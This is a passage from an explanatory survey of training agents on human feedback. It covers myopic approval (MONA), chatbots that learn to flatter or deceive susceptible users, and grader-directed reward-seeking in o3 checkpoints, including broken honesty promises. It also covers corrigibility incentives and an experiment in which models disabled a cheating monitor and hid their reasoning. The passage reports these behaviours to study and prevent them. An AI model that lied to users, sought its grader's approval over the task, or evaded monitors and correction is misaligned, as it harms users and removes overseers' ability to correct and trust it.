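The agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval for an action equals the true value of taking it and then letting an expert take over, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it chooses the best action at every step, which the expert may not do. This result requires accurate predictions, and it guarantees only that the agent will match or beat the expert, not that it will find the best possible policy. In early 2025, they thought MONA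 was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

Approval must also come from the overseer's prediction, not from the result. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen language model make the decision from the agent's summary, and used the outcome as approval for the summary. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone influenced the frozen model too. If an overseer waits for the final reward and passes it back to each step, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

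Farquhar and colleagues prefer approval that does not depend on outcomes, and they deal with flattery in other ways. This conflicts with the advice to show trainers the consequences of an answer before they rate it, as RLHS does. Trainers who see the consequences are harder to fool with a pleasant but harmful reply, but an agent can learn to produce consequences that look good through steps that nobody understands. Showing the consequences seems the better choice for a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, because there are few steps to combine. The argument for keeping outcomes out of the approval is stronger for an agent that works alone for hours.

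MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also benefits from anything that raises the approval for its current action, such as misleading the overseer about that action. Decoupled approval addresses part of this problem, as long as tampering with the feedback raises all scores equally.

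Heath tried to replace the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with something closer to what a designer would have. Two models learned from examples to predict how likely an action was to lead to intended behaviour and to cheating, and the difference between the two predictions served as approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that can hardly do the task has little chance to cheat at it, so this result is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath thinks longer training might restore the agent's ability to do the task or bring the cheating back.

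### Chatbots that learn which users to manipulate

A chatbot can influence its feedback within a single reply, because the person who reads the reply also rates it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round of training, they collected new conversations between the model and these users, then made the best-rated replies more probable and the worst-rated ones less probable.

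| Task | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A user who tried it and enjoyed it at first | To leave out the risks |
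| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Only some of these cases involve tampering. The users in the therapy-style chats already wanted encouragement, so their ratings accurately reflected what they wanted at the time. The designer's mistake was to treat those ratings as a measure of good advice. In the booking task, the user's rating was based on a false belief that the model's reply had created. In the advice task, the reply changed what the user did and how they felt afterwards, which raised the rating. Williams and colleagues admit that this task is unrealistic because every user who tried the harmful behavior had a good experience.

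They also made the therapy-style chats more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else normal advice. It had to treat the two groups differently to get the highest score, because the other 98% would have rated the same encouragement badly. Such behaviour is easy to miss, since a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with users who reward harmful encouragement.

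The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training, even as 75% of the data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped more, but in the booking task the model stopped lying to users and learned to discourage them from travelling instead, with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

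All the users were simulated, so these results don't show how often real ones would reward such replies.

### Whether other models do the same

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these tasks and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more each model exploited them than the others.

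Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy-style chats (a rank correlation of −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model did so less than every smaller one) but more in the advice and political tasks (+0.81 and +0.72). In the therapy-style chats, the prompt cast the model as a therapist and described the user's weaknesses. In the other two tasks, the model was a general assistant and had to infer the user's weaknesses from how they wrote. Further experiments traced the reversal to differences like these. A designer therefore can't assume that a larger model will be safer, or that a result from one task will carry over to another.

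Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm from Williams and colleagues, who selected the best and worst conversations from a large pool. This selection made a rare harmful reply more likely to enter the training data in the original experiment. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a model that learns only from its own typical replies keeps some protection from its earlier safety training.

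A model can target susceptible users only if it can tell who they are. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when it can't. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The reward was the user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

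Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers left this rate about the same. Each 10-percentage-point increase in validation-seekers' share of the training users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model also sided more often with posters who weren't at fault, so it had become more likely to side with posters in general but distinguished the two groups about as well as before.

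Asking for honesty hardly helped. The rate rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who wrote that they wanted to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who made no request. When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model behaved much more like the one that Williams and colleagues had trained. It sided with at least 96% of the users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest.

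Hiding information about users from the model therefore reduces the flattery but extends it to everyone, including people who asked for the opposite. Standard sycophancy tests did not detect this change or most of the harm in the earlier experiment.

### Trainers who stop looking

An agent can also change its trainer without saying anything misleading. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. People who have to approve one step after another stop reading what they approve. If a developer then trains the next model on those approvals, the model learns to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful reading even less likely.

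Suppose that 20% of an agent's plans are bad and that the trainer approves every good one. An alert trainer who catches 90% of the bad plans will approve 82 plans out of 100, including 2 bad ones. A tired trainer who catches half of them will approve 90, including 10 bad ones. Judged by its approval rate, the agent does better with the tired trainer, although its plans are the same.

Mitchell and colleagues support this with research on automation and reports from people who supervise coding agents, but they haven't tested whether such training makes a model worse. Their suggestions are easy enough to try anyway. A designer can plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the trainer catches, or check whether the trainer is spending less time on each decision while approving just as often. If so, the designer should leave those approvals out of the training data and give the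 trainer a break.

### When a change of mind is legitimate

In the cases so far, it has been fairly clear what the true feedback would have been. For example, the trainer would have pressed "bad" if the trolley hadn't blocked the camera. But when the agent changes what the person wants, there may be no fact about what the true feedback would have been.

Suppose a music assistant learns from a listener's ratings. The listener gives jazz 8 out of 10 and pop 5. If the assistant plays only pop, then after four sessions the listener will give pop 10 and jazz 3. The table shows the total over 12 sessions.

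| Which ratings count | Only jazz | Only pop |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings the listener gives at the time | 96 | 100 |
| The listener's original tastes | 96 | 60 |
| The tastes the listener would have after the change | 36 | 120 |

An assistant that maximises total ratings will change the listener's taste, while a myopic one will play jazz because a rating of 8 is higher than a 5. It is unclear whether the myopic assistant is right, because the ratings would be the same whether the listener had discovered something new to enjoy or got hooked on something worse.

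Uesato and colleagues want an assistant to follow the user's current preferences and have no incentive to influence them. This rules out an assistant that makes its users easier to please. Taken strictly, it also counts against one that persuades a smoker to quit, if the smoker doesn't yet want to. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, allows for such changes in preferences, and lists new information from an AI among the reasons people might want to give it a different goal. His method is meant to ensure that the AI accepts the new goal. He leaves it to other researchers to decide which moment's preferences should count.

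Judging by the person's later preferences has the opposite weakness, because the person will approve of any manipulation that works well enough. Comparing the result with what the person would have come to want without the agent also has problems. The music assistant has to play something, and whatever it plays will affect the listener's taste. Without the assistant, advertisers might have shaped that taste, and it is hard to see why their influence should be the standard. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal prevents harmful influence without relying on unrealistic assumptions.

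Decoupled approval doesn't fully solve this problem either. It fails if the agent persuades the trainer that pop is better than jazz, because only the score for pop goes up. If a joke puts the trainer in a good mood and raises every score by the same amount, the effect cancels out.

The means may be easier to judge than the result. Telling a user that a failed booking succeeded is wrong whatever the user comes to want, because it depends on the user believing something false. The remark about the weather in New York could be true, but it is manipulative because the model learned to make it when the booking tool had failed. A designer can check for this by running the same conversations with a working tool and counting how often the model still brings up the weather.

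## Testing the trained agent and keeping it open to correction

High scores during training show that the coffee robot learned to earn its trainer's approval. Before anyone relies on the robot, the designer also needs to know whether it delivers coffee safely without its trainer, and whether people can still change what it does.

### Four tests before the agent goes to work

The designer starts by measuring the task objective separately from the feedback. With learning switched off, the robot makes deliveries in situations it hasn't met before, and someone who gave no feedback counts how many cups arrive and how many spill. A reward model trained on the feedback can't replace this count, because it reproduces the trainer's mistakes. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness. To be 95% confident that the robot spills on less than 2% of deliveries, the designer needs about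 150 runs without a spill.

Next, the designer withdraws the feedback while learning is still off. If the robot's behaviour changes, it was treating the trainer's signals or presence as instructions. The designer then switches learning back on and leaves the robot alone for as long as it will normally work unsupervised. Its habits may fade, especially those that only the trainer taught, such as keeping clear of people.

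The next test is to have people who don't know what the original trainer rewarded judge recordings of the finished agent. If they object to something the original trainer liked, the agent may have learned one person's taste or blind spot. A chatbot may also tailor its answers to whoever it is talking to, so the designer should give it the same requests from users with different backgrounds and compare the answers.

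Finally, the designer reverses an earlier instruction and counts the signals needed to change the behaviour. Suppose someone replaces the slippery rug with a carpet, and the trainer now wants the robot to go straight. The counts below assume the trainer only presses "bad" after left turns. COACH, the actor-critic method, has a learning rate of 0.4, and TAMER has a step size of 0.3.

| Robot before the reversal | "Bad" presses until it prefers going straight |
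|---|---|
| TAMER, predicting +1 for left and −0.3 for straight | 3 |
| COACH, turning left 90% of the time | 14 |
| COACH, turning left 99% of the time | About 130 |

In COACH, praising the new behaviour works much faster than punishing the old one. If the robot turns left 90% of the time, one "good" after it goes straight shifts its preferences as much as nine "bad" presses after left turns. At 99%, one "good" shifts them as much as 99 "bad" presses. The trainer could therefore block the corridor for a few runs and praise the robot for going straight. If a robot needs many more signals than its algorithm predicts, either the feedback isn't reaching the algorithm or the robot is avoiding the feedback.

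### Does the agent want to do the task or please the grader?

An agent that pursues approval can pass all four tests as long as approval and the task call for the same behaviour. To find out which one the agent is pursuing, the designer has to create a situation in which they call for different behaviour. In a well-known example, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run right rather than to seek the coin, and nobody could have noticed the difference without moving the coin.

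A language model can also form beliefs about its *grader*, the process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for an odd number, but the model answered 4 after stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

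Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) points out that neither implies the other. For example, a model might hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader.

Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt is a cheap test, but a capable model may recognise it. One model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that this was what graders would reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training:

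1. They wrote a description of a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model expanded the description into thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. These described what each party wanted, but never how an AI behaved.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
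4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style.

The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the two copies use a style. If the first copy uses it in 80% of answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The second party is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too, and follow the grader to help those users.

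The main experiment used four saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The parties were a grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

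Højmark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
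| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was usually honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and usually dishonest when it believed only OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. An evaluation that visibly rewards honesty would therefore have made this model look much more trustworthy than it was.

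To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version meant to please users slightly favoured the grader over them, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested a gpt-oss-120b model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. That model's average grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

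The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly involves short coding tasks and automatic graders, so it doesn't show how much reward-seeking results from human feedback. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, which makes a negative result hard to interpret. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the new documents may not have changed its beliefs enough.

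### Why varied training may not help

Training a model on more kinds of tasks may not teach it the real goal. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had proposed a similar hypothesis, based on a toy model.

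Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same task, training could reinforce both a trick that works only on that task and a general habit of working out what the grader wants, each up to 1,000 times. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 tasks, training can reinforce a trick that works on only one task at most 10 times, but it can still reinforce the general habit up to 1,000 times.

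Training on varied tasks can favour doing what the user intends as well as reward-seeking, since both work across many tasks. Variety can't separate the two motives if the grader scores both equally well, and when the grader's judgement differs from the user's intention, training favours the reward-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that could do equally well in training, so a small grader gap doesn't prove that a model is pursuing the task.

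### Why an agent might avoid correction

A *corrigible* agent lets people correct, retrain or stop it. Almost any goal can give an agent that plans ahead a reason to resist this, because the agent judges the future by its current goal. If the coffee robot wants to make as many deliveries as possible and expects feedback to teach it to wait for pedestrians, it also expects to make fewer deliveries afterwards. It could protect its current goal by staying out of the trainer's sight or by behaving well only while the trainer is watching. In Stuart Russell's words, quoted by Hudson, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so the robot also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

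This reasoning applies only to an agent that looks ahead and understands that feedback can change it, so it does not apply to a TAMER robot that considers only the next evaluation.

Simple rules against resisting correction can backfire. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for a delivery, discounted by one step with γ = 0.9. On the direct route, the trainer tries to stop the robot half the time, so the route is worth 9 if the robot ignores stop requests and 4.5 on average if it obeys them. The robot could also take an extra step to disable the stop signal, which makes the delivery worth 8.1. If the designer only forbids the robot from ignoring requests, its best choice is to disable the signal. A robot that is rewarded enough for stopping will try to provoke stop requests.

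### A goal that accepts changes

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns an existing goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist:

1. With every action, the agent can choose to accept or refuse updates that arrive through an official channel. Refusing costs nothing, so the agent has no reason to spend effort on blocking updates in other ways.
2. The program predicts how well each action would serve the *original* goal if the agent refused updates.
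3. It pays the agent this prediction as a reward for the action, whether the agent accepts or refuses. The discount factor is 0, so the agent gains nothing from protecting its future goal.
4. It adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting.
5. It pays the reward after the agent has chosen the action but before the agent carries it out, so that the action can't tamper with the payment.

With δ at 0.1, the robot's choices look like this:

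| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse to stop | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Go directly, accept a request to stop | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Disable the signal first, refuse | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Disable the signal first, accept | 8.1 | 8.2 |

The robot now prefers to go directly and stop if someone asks. The bonus gives it no reason to provoke requests, because the robot gets the same bonus whether or not one arrives. Like MONA, the method makes the agent consider only its immediate reward, but that reward comes from the agent's own prediction instead of an overseer's.

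Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and, until someone requests an update, performs as well as the original. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself for its own sake. The performance guarantee also assumes that an action has the same effects on the world whichever goal the agent has. Blocking an update outside the official channel must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or the agent might still block it. In a large task, a neural network has to estimate the predictions, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in those estimates.

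Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to disable an unofficial stop signal but leave the official one working. It usually did so with the transformation and almost never with the alternatives, which included a hard-coded rule to accept official updates.

The other grid world resembles the test of reversing an instruction. The agent earned reward for picking ripe or unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that taught it to pick only ripe fruit. With the transformation, the agent still accepted updates and came closest to picking fruit as if they did not exist. Large rewards for updates worked almost as well, but often led the agent to walk past ripe fruit in search of an update.

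In a third experiment, three language models were given programming tests that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal and knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time on average. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate was 1.0%, and attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about as often as before (92.2% against 87.0%). The experiment shows that models can follow a description of the goal, but it does not show that training would make the goal last.

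Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that if an agent adds up future rewards with a discount factor between 0 and 1, no single reward can guarantee all the standard requirements for corrigibility across a broad class of problems. Hudson's method avoids this result by setting the discount factor to 0. Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

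Neither approach makes an agent harmless. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, and that whoever controls the official channel could give it a harmful goal. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people guarantees the other, and that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever stop being corrigible. Checks over a limited period are possible, so a designer should repeat the acceptance tests after every substantial change.

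### Keeping the overseer able to correct

An agent that accepts every correction still needs someone who notices its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down a person's ability to notice them. They base this argument on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the hardest cases.

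In some studies, experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other research links heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. An early brain-recording study found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. There is good evidence that people miss errors in automated work, but weaker evidence on how quickly supervising an agent erodes skill and whether the loss is permanent.

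Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. Better explanations may not solve the problem either, since tired people may not read them and a wrong explanation can make a bad decision look reasonable.

Besides planting errors to test overseers, Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to slow the decline:

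- The overseer records a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The overseer regularly does the task without the agent.
- Someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work checks it.
- Reviewers compare the agent's summary of its work with the log of its actions.

Such measures have drawbacks. Monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

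Another option is to make each judgement easier. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a model helps non-experts specify a website. The model divides the job into a tree of small topics and, for each one, asks the user to pick from a few options or rank them. Users can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The model summarises the answers, revises the remaining topics and finally writes a detailed specification.

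In 37 test cases, another model checked how many of the user's hidden requirements each specification met. With GPT-5, specifications met 67.0% of the requirements after small questions and 50.3% after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 55.4% and 35.9%. A language model given the requirements simulated the users in these tests. Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert for ten cases, and the specifications improved as that person answered more questions.

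The answers are instructions, since they immediately affect what the model writes. Zhou and colleagues also used them as feedback, again with simulated users, to train a smaller model to ask fewer questions that received a "don't care". They measured the task objective separately, which mattered because a model could avoid "don't care" answers without learning anything useful. The share of requirements met rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%. On the three parts of the specification left out of training, it fell from about 50.0% to 48.7%. Adding rewards based on the hidden requirements raised the overall share to 55.9%, but a designer wouldn't normally have those requirements.

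A simulated user can answer the fiftieth question as carefully as the first, so these experiments don't show whether small questions keep a real person attentive. A designer can check a person's attention by occasionally repeating an earlier question with the options in a different order. If the person's answers no longer match, the questions should stop for the day.
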